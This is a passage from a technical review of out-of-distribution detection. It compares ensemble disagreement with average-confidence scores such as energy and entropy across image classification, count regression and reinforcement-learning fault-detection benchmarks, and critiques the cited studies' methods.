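Energy is low when at least one logit is large, so high energy suggests an OOD input. Logits of 4, 1 and 0 give an energy of −4.07. Adding 10 to each lowers it to −14.07, although the softmax probabilities stay the same. Energy therefore uses the overall level of the logits, which the softmax discards. This helps detect OOD inputs if, after training, that level is higher on ID inputs than on OOD inputs.

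The table gives averages over the nine OOD sets and the FPR95, the share of OOD images accepted at 95% ID acceptance, for two of them:

| Score | Networks | Mean AUROC | Mean FPR95 | FPR95, iNaturalist | FPR95, similar classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 5 | 0.835 | 78.8% | 90.1% | 84.2% |
| Entropy | 1 | 0.860 | 62.1% | 59.2% | 82.3% |
| Entropy of the mean | 5 | 0.882 | 58.0% | 57.2% | 80.9% |
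| Average member entropy | 5 | 0.881 | 57.5% | 52.3% | 80.4% |
| Energy | 1 | 0.886 | 47.7% | 46.2% | 82.6% |
| Average energy | 5 | 0.902 | 43.4% | 40.1% | 80.5% |

Mutual information computed from five networks did worse than the predictive entropy of a single network. The energy score of a single network had a lower mean FPR95 than any entropy-based score computed from all five, so the choice of score mattered more than the number of networks.

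Energy's lead came from the more distinctive OOD sets. On the similar ImageNet classes, every score accepted at least 80% of the OOD images. Average energy had an AUROC of 0.776 there, slightly below mutual information at 0.779 and further below average member entropy at 0.798.

The test used only one ensemble of five members. Estimates of spread from so few members are noisy, as the theory section showed, and this noise may explain part of the deficit.

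### Why mutual information fell behind

Average member entropy was high on many of the OOD images, and Xia and Bouganis argue that this kept mutual information low. Mutual information is large only when members disagree confidently. If every member is unsure, their predictions overlap, and an OOD image can score lower than an ID image for which two members confidently predict different classes.

The low scores mean that the five members were mostly unsure about the same classes, since the limits on mutual information allow higher scores. With five members, mutual information cannot exceed $\ln 5$, or 1.61 nats. It also cannot exceed 5.30 nats minus the average member entropy, because the entropy of the mean is at most $\ln 200$, or 5.30 nats. This second limit is the tighter one only if average member entropy is above 3.69 nats, the uncertainty of an even split between 40 classes. Below that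 level, the members could each be unsure about a different group of classes and still reach 1.61 nats.

The exception was ImageNet-O, where mutual information was the best score. This set contains OOD images selected because a trained network classifies them confidently. Xia and Bouganis suggest that each ensemble member was therefore confident, which left room for the members to disagree. They cite a similar effect in machine translation, where disagreement revealed models that confidently copied an unfamiliar input instead of translating it. Spread may thus be most useful on OOD inputs that average confidence misses.

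### Does disagreement add anything to average uncertainty?

A score that performs badly alone can still help in combination with another. Let $A$ be the members' average uncertainty about an input and $V$ their spread. Together they support the conclusion that the input is OOD in proportion to the likelihood ratio

$$\frac{p(A,V\mid\text{OOD})}{p(A,V\mid\text{ID})}=\frac{p(A\mid\text{OOD})}{p(A\mid\text{ID})}\cdot\frac{p(V\mid A,\text{OOD})}{p(V\mid A,\text{ID})}.$$

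If inputs with the same $A$ have the same distribution of $V$ whether they are ID or OOD, the last factor is 1 and the best possible detector can ignore the spread.

Xia and Bouganis found that, among images with the same average member entropy, mutual information was about the same on ID and OOD data, except that it was slightly higher on the texture images. Mutual information also varied far less than average member entropy, so adding the two to get the entropy of the mean gave nearly the same results as using average member entropy alone.

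In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) tested the same idea on more ensembles, ten trained on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet. They used the total variance as $V$ and the matching average from the quadratic identity as $A$. Overall, the variance was higher on shifted images than on ID images, as expected from the usual argument for spread. At fixed $A$, the difference in average variance was only a few percentage points or not statistically significant.

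However, their shifted images belonged to the training classes. CINIC-10, for example, has the same ten classes as CIFAR-10 but uses photographs from ImageNet. A network can classify such images correctly, so the experiment does not directly cover objects of an unknown class. The histograms of Xia and Bouganis cover such objects, but only for one ensemble.

Abe and colleagues also asked what the variance measures, if it does not measure unfamiliarity. Their answer uses the Brier score $B(p)$, the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the true label, written as 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Averaging the members' predictions improves this score by exactly the total variance:

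$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_m B(p_m)-B(\mu)=V.$$

High variance therefore identifies the inputs on which an ensemble improves most over its average member. A larger single network also improved on many of the same inputs. On CIFAR-10, the gain from an ensemble of ResNet-18 networks correlated at 0.81 with the gain from one wider network with nearly the same overall performance. For a different architecture tested on CINIC-10, the correlation was 0.61.

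Abe and colleagues conclude that a larger network could provide everything that diversity captures. The correlations allow some difference, and an ensemble gives a variance for every input, while a large network does not show where it has improved on smaller ones. But that variance barely helps detection if the last factor in the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

An ensemble can outperform a single network of similar size, depending on the detector. *Revisiting Deep Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Fang, Tao and colleagues, 2023) compares three DenseNet-121 networks, with 24 million parameters in total, with one ResNet-50 of 25.6 million. With ODIN, the ensemble had a lower FPR95 on texture images than the ResNet-50 (47.9% against 56.0%). With a gradient-based detector, the single network generally did better. The architectures differ in more than size, so the comparison cannot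 isolate the effect of size. The ensemble also used averaged outputs instead of their spread, so its better result with ODIN is not evidence that disagreement improves detection.

### Why averaging helps

Xia and Bouganis explain the benefit of an ensemble by treating each member as a separate detector. Members make mistakes on different images, so some mistakes cancel when their scores are averaged. To formalise this, they convert member $m$'s score $U_m$ into a probability $q_m=aU_m+b$ that the input is OOD. For an OOD input, Jensen's inequality gives

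$$-\ln\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_m q_m\right)\le\frac{1}{M}\sum_m(-\ln q_m),$$

and the same holds for $1-q_m$ on an ID input. The averaged detector's logarithmic loss is therefore never worse than the average loss of its members.

The guarantee does not extend to AUROC. If one member ranks a pair of inputs correctly by a narrow margin and another ranks it wrongly by a wide margin, the average ranks it wrongly.

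In the ImageNet test, averaging raised the mean AUROC of energy from 0.886 to 0.902. A rough calculation suggests that the gain was small because the members' energies varied mostly together. If energies were normally distributed with equal variance on ID and OOD inputs, this gain would imply that the members shared about 84% of the variance within each group. Averaging cannot remove shared variance, so even an infinitely large ensemble would reach only about 0.906 under the same assumptions.

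Some averages also contain a measure of spread. Xia and Bouganis compute each member's energy and then average the results, while Fang and colleagues average the logits first and compute a single energy. Writing $\bar z$ for the averaged logits and $g$ for the normalised geometric mean of the members' probabilities, the two are related by

$$E(\bar z)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_m E(z_m)+\frac{1}{M}\sum_m\mathrm{KL}(g\,\|\,p_m).$$

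The last term is zero only if all members predict the same probabilities. Two members with logits (5, 0) and (0, 5) have an average energy of −5.01, but their averaged logits, (2.5, 2.5), have an energy of −3.19. The difference of 1.81 comes entirely from disagreement. The published comparisons do not isolate this term, so spread could explain some of the success of averaged logits.

### Ambiguous images

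How well average entropy detects out-of-distribution inputs depends on the in-distribution data. An image that could belong to two classes has high entropy even if the training set contains many like it. Kirsch, Mukhoti and colleagues made this argument in a 2021 workshop paper subtitled *Predictive entropy considered harmful*. Raina illustrates it with DirtyMNIST, an equal mix of ordinary and ambiguous digits. The softmax entropy of networks trained on this mixture does not separate the digits well from images of clothing.

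The entropy of the mean prediction can rank an ambiguous digit above an OOD image. If four of five members are certain that a shoe is a 4 and one is certain that it is a 9, the entropy is 0.50, below the 0.69 for a digit where every member splits its probability evenly between two classes. Mutual information ranks them correctly, with 0.50 for the shoe and 0 for the digit.

The proportion of ambiguous images affects the threshold too. If half the ID images are ambiguous and these have the highest entropies, accepting 95% of all ID images means accepting 90% of the ambiguous ones. Any OOD image with lower entropy than the most uncertain accepted ID image also passes.

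This argument counts against average member entropy and softmax confidence, but less clearly against energy. Logits of 10, 10 and 0 favor two classes equally, yet their energy is −10.7, lower than the −10.0 for logits of 10, 0 and 0. An energy detector can therefore score a familiar but ambiguous image as strongly in-distribution without comparing members.

ImageNet also contains difficult ID images. The individual networks in Xia and Bouganis's test misclassified 19% of their ID images, and average entropy still beat mutual information. DirtyMNIST shows that mutual information can do better when ambiguous images are common, but its ambiguous half is artificial, so it doesn't show how often this happens in practice.

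### Other measures of disagreement

Mutual information may also be the wrong measure of spread. Raina kept the same members and compared it with the relative spread of the predicted class's logit, the effective-sample-size score described earlier. The members were 500 networks drawn from a variational posterior, so a small sample cannot explain the results. The table shows the share of OOD images accepted at 95% ID acceptance:

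| ID data / OOD data | Mutual information | Relative logit spread | Entropy of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 / house numbers (SVHN) | 33.6% | 16.1% | 21.6% |
| CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | 53.5% | 44.4% | 50.7% |
| CIFAR-10 / scenes | 41.9% | 25.7% | 36.9% |
| CIFAR-10 / textures | 43.8% | 34.0% | 37.1% |
| MNIST / clothing | 28.6% | 8.7% | 6.0% |
| MNIST / many alphabets | 18.5% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
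| MNIST / Japanese characters | 15.0% | 11.7% | 15.6% |
| MNIST / letters (notMNIST) | 24.8% | 22.4% | 22.1% |

Relative logit spread beat mutual information in every row, so much of mutual information's weakness on these data came from its formula. The results against entropy were mixed. Entropy missed fewer OOD images in three of the four MNIST tests and had the higher AUROC on CIFAR-100, 0.903 against 0.898. On house numbers, relative logit spread missed far fewer OOD images at the chosen threshold, but its AUROC was only 0.002 higher.

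The new score also rises when average confidence falls, so disagreement may not explain its success. Comparing it with the average top logit or average energy of the same members would have shown how much the spread contributed, but Raina did not report either.

The way Raina created variation on CIFAR-10 raises a further question. At prediction time, Raina multiplied the standard deviations of the last layer's weights by 100. Suppose this noise dominates and has the same standard deviation $\sigma$ for every weight. Write $h$ for the features entering the last layer, $\bar w$ for the mean weights of the predicted class and $\alpha$ for the angle between $h$ and $\bar w$. Ignoring the bias term, the relative spread is

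$$\frac{\sigma\lVert h\rVert}{\bar w^\top h}=\frac{\sigma}{\lVert\bar w\rVert\cos\alpha}.$$

For a given predicted class, the formula depends only on the angle, which a single network can supply. The real members also varied in earlier layers, so the formula is at most an approximation. But it shows that a spread score can succeed without relying on what separate models have learned.

The variance-gated score of Gillis and colleagues has a similar ambiguity. It compares the gap between the two leading classes with their standard deviations. They tested it with house numbers as ID data and CIFAR-10 as OOD data. With five heads on a shared network, the score had an AUROC of 0.941, similar to that of mutual information. The score's FPR95 was 17.3%, compared with 25.6% for $K$, the expected pairwise KL divergence.

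Adding heads did not improve detection. With ten heads, the variance-gated score's FPR95 rose to 23.8%. With 100, its AUROC was about 0.92, while the AUROC of $K$ fell to 0.891. Gillis and colleagues attribute the decline to $K$ having no upper bound.

The variance-gated score led most clearly when Gillis and colleagues combined the heads with dropout. Its AUROC was 0.934 in every configuration, about 0.02 above the other disagreement measures. On CIFAR-10, heads with dropout had an average variance of only 0.00034, compared with 0.0024 for five heads without it. With so little disagreement, the score is close to one minus the average confidence, so its lead may reflect confidence more than spread.

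The main results compare the score only with other disagreement measures, on one pair of datasets, so they cannot establish whether it detects OOD inputs better than average confidence does. Gillis and colleagues say the score is poorly suited to OOD detection when the shift appears mainly in classes outside the top two.

### How test design changes the ranking

A detector's rank can depend on details that hardly affect classification. *Why Out-of-Distribution Detection Experiments Are Not Reliable* (Szyc, Walkowiak and Maciejewski, 2023) varied such details for seven single-network detectors. Three public versions of a ResNet classified CIFAR-10 with accuracies between 92.9% and 94.5%, but with house numbers as OOD data, the energy score's AUROC was 0.890, 0.799 and 0.701. Softmax confidence beat energy for all three versions on that data, but energy was slightly better for two of them when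 CIFAR-100 was the OOD data.

They then trained one architecture from ten random seeds. Accuracy varied by about 0.3 percentage points, but the AUROC of a nearest-neighbour detector on house numbers had a range of 50 points. Scores based on logits were more stable, though Szyc and colleagues report in their supplement that the share of house numbers the energy score rejected at 95% ID acceptance had a range of 10.7 points. Drawing a different random sample of OOD images from the same dataset changed the AUROC by at most 1.5 points.

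Raina's 5.5-point advantage over entropy on house numbers is smaller than the seed-to-seed range for energy, and Raina does not report how its results vary across training runs. But both of Raina's scores used the same members, so the difference between them may vary less than either score alone.

Fang and colleagues found similar instability on ImageNet. Their five DenseNet-121 networks had accuracies between 74.25% and 74.46%. On iNaturalist, the FPR95 of RankFeat, a detector that modifies the network's features, ranged from 46.6% to 84.7%. RankFeat did 31 points worse than energy on one network and 14 points better on another.

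Ensembles reduce this variation. Averaging the logits of four networks lowered the energy score's mean FPR95 on iNaturalist from 55.3% to 49.2%, and its standard deviation from 3.4 to 1.0 points. The 1.0-point figure is probably an underestimate, because any two groups of four drawn from the same five networks share at least three members.

The advantage of energy over softmax confidence also depends on the architecture. Fang and colleagues trained three vision transformers on ImageNet, and the table compares their average FPR95 with that of the DenseNets:

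| OOD data | DenseNet, softmax confidence | DenseNet, energy | Transformer, softmax confidence | Transformer, energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 58.4% | 55.3% | 46.7% | 59.3% |
| Scenes (SUN) | 70.4% | 56.1% | 65.1% | 73.6% |
| Scenes (Places) | 72.7% | 62.2% | 68.1% | 77.3% |
| Textures | 66.3% | 51.4% | 61.6% | 59.0% |

Energy was better on all four datasets for the DenseNets but on only one for the transformers. Average energy's large lead in Xia and Bouganis's test may therefore be specific to convolutional networks such as ResNet-50. Training can also matter. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) study its effect in *One Model, Many Behaviors* by running 21 detectors on 56 ResNet-50 networks.

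OOD test sets can also include ID images by mistake. *In or Out?*, a study of OOD test sets for the full 1,000 ImageNet classes, reports that in some of them more than half the images contain an object from an ID class. If half the images in such a set were really ID, a detector that perfectly separated true ID images from true OOD images would have an AUROC of only 0.75 and an FPR95 of about 48%. Xia and Bouganis used 200 ID classes, which lowers the risk of this overlap but does not remove it.

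*The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) used a skin-lesion classifier and treated images with ink marks as OOD. It reports that two detectors had a significantly lower AUROC when the ink's colour differed from the lesion's, even though such marks are more conspicuous.

### A pretrained vision transformer

Training several large networks takes a lot of compute, so *Perturb and Correct* (Quint, 2026) builds an ensemble from one pretrained vision transformer with 86.6 million parameters. To create each member, Quint added random noise to one layer near the end of the network, then refitted the next layer by least squares to keep that layer's output on 32,768 training images close to the original. The members should then agree on images similar to the training images and may differ on others.

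With ImageNet as ID data, a 20-member ensemble had an AUROC of 0.765 on similar OOD images and 0.879 on more distant ones. Softmax confidence from the original network scored 0.735 and 0.860. Without the refitting step, the same noise gave 0.725 and 0.844, so random variation alone was not enough to beat softmax confidence.

Quint scored these members by the entropy of their averaged prediction, so the experiment does not compare spread with average confidence. It also does not isolate the benefit of the ensemble, because the original network was scored by softmax confidence instead of entropy. In the test by Xia and Bouganis, switching from softmax confidence to entropy raised a single network's mean AUROC from 0.845 to 0.860.

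A detector that measures how far the network's features lie from those of each training class did better, at 0.788 and 0.926. Quint's analysis found that this detector worked best on similar OOD images when it used the directions in which the features of ID images vary least. The noise changed the members' features mainly in the directions of greatest variation. The detector may have done better because an image can be unusual in a direction in which the members' features barely differ, so their predictions still agree.

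## Tests with numerical predictions and reinforcement learning

Unlike class probabilities, numerical predictions such as a robot's next position have no fixed limits, so their variance is unbounded too. The outputs can also have different units, and each member may predict the outcome's noise as well as its average. A spread score therefore has to put the outputs on a common scale and separate disagreement between members from predicted noise.

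### Disagreement and predicted noise

Suppose member $m$ predicts an outcome with mean $\mu_m$ and noise variance $\sigma_m^2$. As with class probabilities, pick a member at random and draw an outcome $y$ from its prediction. The mean of $y$ is $\bar\mu$, the average of the $\mu_m$, and the mean of $y^2$ is the average of $\sigma_m^2+\mu_m^2$. Subtracting $\bar\mu^2$ gives the law of total variance for numerical predictions:

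$$\mathrm{Var}(y)=\underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m\sigma_m^2}_{\text{average noise variance}}+\underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m(\mu_m-\bar\mu)^2}_{\text{variance of the means}}.$$

Two members that predict 10 and 14, each with a noise variance of 1, have a total variance of 1 + 4 = 5. Two members that both predict 12 with a noise variance of 5 have the same total, although they agree. The variance of the means distinguishes these cases, since it is 4 for the first pair and 0 for the second. It does not detect disagreement about the noise, however. Two members that both predict 12, but with noise variances of 1 and 9, also have a total variance of 5 and a variance of the means of 0.

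The total therefore resembles the entropy of the mean in classification, and the variance of the means resembles mutual information. Young, Jenkins and colleagues (2025) used the total as their OOD score in *Fully Heteroscedastic Count Regression with Deep Double Poisson Networks*. Their networks predicted star ratings, from 1 to 5, from the text of Amazon reviews of garden products. The reviews were the ID data, and verses from the King James Bible were the OOD data. The ensembles they compared each had five networks and differed in the kind of distribution those networks could predict.

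Members that predicted a normal distribution, which can have any mean and variance, gave an AUROC of 0.840. The double Poisson distribution, which covers only whole numbers but also allows almost any variance, gave 0.854, or 0.887 with a modified training loss. Ordinary Poisson members gave 0.330 and negative binomial members 0.280, both much worse than chance.

The law of total variance may explain this. Total variance is the average noise variance plus the variance of the members' means, and because a Poisson distribution's variance equals its mean, the average noise variance is the average predicted rating. If all five members predict 4.8 stars for a review, its total variance is 4.8. If they predict 2, 3, 3, 3 and 4 for a Bible verse, the total is 3.0 + 0.4 = 3.4, so the verse looks more familiar even though the members disagree about it. The variance of the means alone would rank the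 two correctly, at 0 for the review and 0.4 for the verse. The sharpness figures that Young and colleagues report fit this explanation, since they imply a median total variance of about 4.8 for the Poisson ensemble on reviews.

The experiment shows that total variance can detect OOD text when the members are free to predict any amount of noise. It doesn't show that disagreement between members helps, because Young and colleagues did not score the variance of the members' means separately. On Bible verses, the double Poisson ensembles seemed to default to one broad prediction that would suit an average review. If every member did this, the average noise variance would rise while the variance of their means stayed low. Young and colleagues acknowledge that having only one OOD experiment limits their conclusions.

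### Outputs with different units

Suppose each member predicts a position in millimetres and an angle in radians. On input A, the standard deviations across members are 20 mm and 0.02 radians. On input B, they are 10 mm and 0.3 radians. The L2 norm of the raw numbers depends almost entirely on the position:

| Scale | Input A | Input B | Ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Millimetres and radians | 20.0 | 10.0 | A |
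| Metres and radians | 0.028 | 0.30 | B |
| Divided by typical ID spreads | 2.0 | 6.1 | B |

Changing millimetres to metres reverses the order, although the predictions are the same. The last row avoids this by dividing each standard deviation by its typical value on held-out ID inputs, here 10 mm and 0.05 radians. Input A becomes (2, 0.4) and input B becomes (1, 6), so the standard deviation of B's angle is six times its typical value. Dividing by the standard deviation of the training labels would also remove the units, but an output on which the members always disagree widely could still dominate the score.

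Separate scaling ignores correlations between outputs. Covariance-based scaling accounts for them. Let $f_m$ be the vector of member $m$'s predictions, $\bar f$ the average of these vectors, and $C$ the typical covariance of the members' predictions on ID inputs. The score is

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_m(f_m-\bar f)^\top C^{-1}(f_m-\bar f).$$

If the outputs are uncorrelated, this is the square of the scaled L2 norm, or 4.2 for A and 37 for B.

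$C$ is hard to estimate from few members. The deviations $f_m-\bar f$ sum to zero, so $M$ members can vary in at most $M-1$ independent directions on one input. With five members and eight outputs, the estimated covariance has zero variance in at least four directions, so it has no inverse. Pooling the deviations from many ID inputs solves this, provided that one covariance fits all of them.

Another remedy is to add a small constant $\lambda$ to every variance in $C$, as *OOD-RL-Bench* does in a detector that applies the same kind of distance to states. But this brings back the problem of units. In the example, the ID variances are 100 and 0.0025. Adding 1 to both barely changes the position variance but makes the angle variance 401 times as large. The scores become 4.0 for A and 1.1 for B, so A ranks higher again. The outputs should therefore be on a common scale before the constant is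 added.

### Disagreement about the next state

In reinforcement learning, an agent uses rewards to learn a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in each state. *OOD-RL-Bench*, from July 2026, tests whether detectors identify problems that arise after training. It uses LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft with four possible actions and eight state variables: position, velocity, tilt, rate of rotation and two flags for leg contact.

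The detectors learned from ID data consisting of 30 normal flights by one trained policy. The benchmark introduced one of nine faults a third of the way through each test flight. Five faults altered the recorded observations by adding noise, dropping readings, shuffling them, delaying them or abruptly shifting all of them. The other four changed the flight itself. One was a stuck engine control, and the other three made movements the wrong size, with an error that was constant, grew gradually or affected only one action.

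The ensemble detector used several networks trained on random resamples of the normal flights to predict the next state from the current state and action. Its score was the total variance of their predictions. This total adds the variances for position, angle and leg contact without scaling them, so the ranking depends on the simulator's units.

The benchmark compares each score after the fault with the score at the same moment of a normal flight. This matters because scores drift during a flight. When the benchmark labelled the later part of normal flights as faulty, several detectors, including ensemble disagreement, had AUROCs between 0.64 and 0.68 with no fault to find. The table gives averages over the nine faults:

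| Detector | AUROC | False alarms at 95% detection | Mean delay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error of a probabilistic ensemble (PEDM) | 0.874 | 37.8% | 272 |
| Features of recent observations | 0.839 | 38.4% | 49 |
| Density of the state | 0.730 | 60.9% | 163 |
| **Ensemble disagreement** | **0.720** | **64.2%** | **132** |
| Autoencoder reconstruction error | 0.705 | 66.8% | 130 |
| Covariance-scaled distance of the state | 0.649 | 74.3% | 109 |
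| Divergence of nearby trajectories | 0.539 | 74.2% | 262 |
| Accumulated deviations (CUSUM) | 0.495 | 80.6% | 146 |

OOD is the positive class here. For ensemble disagreement, the false-alarm rate ranged from 6.2% to 94.4% depending on the fault, and disagreement was not the best detector for any of the nine faults. The delays are harder to compare because the thresholds differ. PEDM raised an alarm only when a score exceeded the highest one on held-out normal data, while most detectors used a high percentile.

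PEDM also uses an ensemble, but it compares the predictions with what happened next. It draws possible next states from each member and uses the smallest squared distance to the observed next state as its score. Suppose an engine loses half its power while the lander is in a familiar state. The members predict similar next states, so their spread is small, but the lander ends up somewhere else and the prediction error is large. The spread can increase only if the fault later carries the lander into unfamiliar states.

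Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, extended the benchmark to six environments, with ten separately trained policies in each. They based the main comparison on the four faults that met their criteria everywhere: noise, missing readings, an abrupt shift and a stuck control. They chose the severity levels before running any detector. The ensemble score was now the average standard deviation per state variable, which is an L1 norm divided by a constant. The table gives AUROCs:

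| Environment | Ensemble disagreement | Prediction error, one network | PEDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | 0.829 | 0.888 | 0.885 |
| Acrobot (two-link pendulum) | 0.823 | 0.905 | 0.904 |
| HalfCheetah (two-legged runner) | 0.905 | 0.951 | 0.969 |
| Ant (four-legged walker) | 0.912 | 0.947 | 0.961 |
| Humanoid | 0.909 | 0.958 | 0.981 |
| Breakout (video game) | 0.808 | 0.821 | 0.805 |
| *Average* | 0.864 | 0.911 | 0.917 |

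The prediction error of a single network beat ensemble disagreement in all six environments. This is strong evidence for checking the outcome when it is available, but two features of the test favour prediction error. The prediction errors are standardised, whereas the description of the ensemble score includes no such scaling. Also, three of the four faults alter the recorded states, which often makes consecutive records inconsistent. Prediction error is not available for decisions that must come before the outcome, such as whether to take an action.

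The best detector had an average AUROC of 0.958. It compared how well one network predicted each step forwards with how well another predicted it backwards. Mittag and colleagues found that the backward network gave no measurable benefit. Much of the gain came from averaging the score over 20 steps, which added 0.040 at a middle level of severity. Similar averaging might also help detectors that use ensemble disagreement.

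### Disagreement about value

*Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (Danesh, Wabartha and colleagues, 2025) presents UARL, a method for deciding whether a policy trained in simulation is ready for a new environment. It uses the variance among the estimates of several critics, which are networks that estimate the total future reward $Q(s,a)$ from taking action $a$ in state $s$.

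The critics learn in the usual way from a nominal simulation. They also receive data from a simulation with altered physics, such as more friction, where the loss penalises critic $i$ for matching its own training target $t_i$, the immediate reward plus its discounted estimate for the next step:

$$\exp\left(-\frac{(Q_i(s,a)-t_i)^2}{2\delta^2}\right).$$

This term doesn't compare the critics with one another, so two critics can both move away from their targets in the same direction and still agree. The penalty also falls quickly: with the recommended $\delta=0.01$, a gap of 0.03 reduces it to about 1% of its maximum.

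The theoretical argument starts with problems that have finitely many states and actions. Danesh and colleagues assume that rewards and transitions change smoothly, and that training produces critics that agree on nominal data and disagree elsewhere. They argue that any change in the physics must change the true values by at least a proportional amount, but their proof invalidly derives this minimum from an upper bound on the change. For example, if the reward depends only on the action and the policy always takes the same action, changing the friction doesn't change the values.

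Even if a change in friction alters the true values, the variance of the critics' estimates may not rise. Each critic takes only the state and the action as input, so its estimate for a familiar state and action is the same whatever the friction. As with the lander, the variance can rise only when the new physics leads to different states or actions.

The argument then links variance to error. Let $Q^*$ be the true value, $\bar Q$ the critics' average and $\sigma^2$ their variance. Then

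$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_i(Q_i-Q^*)^2=\sigma^2+(\bar Q-Q^*)^2.$$

The identity is correct, but variance measures only part of the error. If the true value is 4 and three critics all predict 10, the average squared error is 36 and the variance is zero. High variance guarantees that the critics' average squared error is high, but their mean can still be right, as when the true value is 4 and two critics predict 2 and 6. Danesh and colleagues accept that low variance does not prove an environment is familiar, and note that a bias shared by all the critics can violate a related assumption.

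The UARL experiments varied the mass, friction or starting noise of simulated walking and swimming robots, and gradually widened the range used in training. The results include plots of critic variance over 100 runs but no AUROC. In the tests that varied the Ant robot's mass, UARL's variance consistently separated ID from OOD runs. Of four other methods designed to handle uncertainty, two failed to separate them and two did so only in some rounds. UARL used only two critics, so its variance on any one input is very noisy, although averaging over a run reduces the noise.

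The paper describes the threshold inconsistently, both as the 5th percentile of variance on in-distribution runs and as a limit that contains 95% of those values. A 5th-percentile threshold would reject 95% of in-distribution runs, so the paper presumably used the 95% limit.

Another test raised HalfCheetah's friction from 0.5 to 0.8 in the middle of a run. Variance rose sharply for UARL but not for three comparison methods. Those three had trained on data with a friction of 0.8, so the change was not OOD for them and their variance should have stayed low. UARL had trained its critics to miss their targets at a friction of 0.6, a change in the same direction as the one in the test.

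Danesh and colleagues also tried UARL on ANYmal-D, a four-legged robot. They recorded ten runs of a safe policy on the real robot and calculated the variance of the new policy's critics on those data. When they trained the new policy with up to 1 kg of mass added or removed, the variance was above the threshold, so they did not deploy it. After they widened the mass range to 3 kg and the friction range similarly, the variance fell below the threshold. The robot then carried a 3 kg load across three surfaces in 60-second trials without failing. They tested only the accepted policy in these trials, so the results do not show whether the rejected one would have failed.
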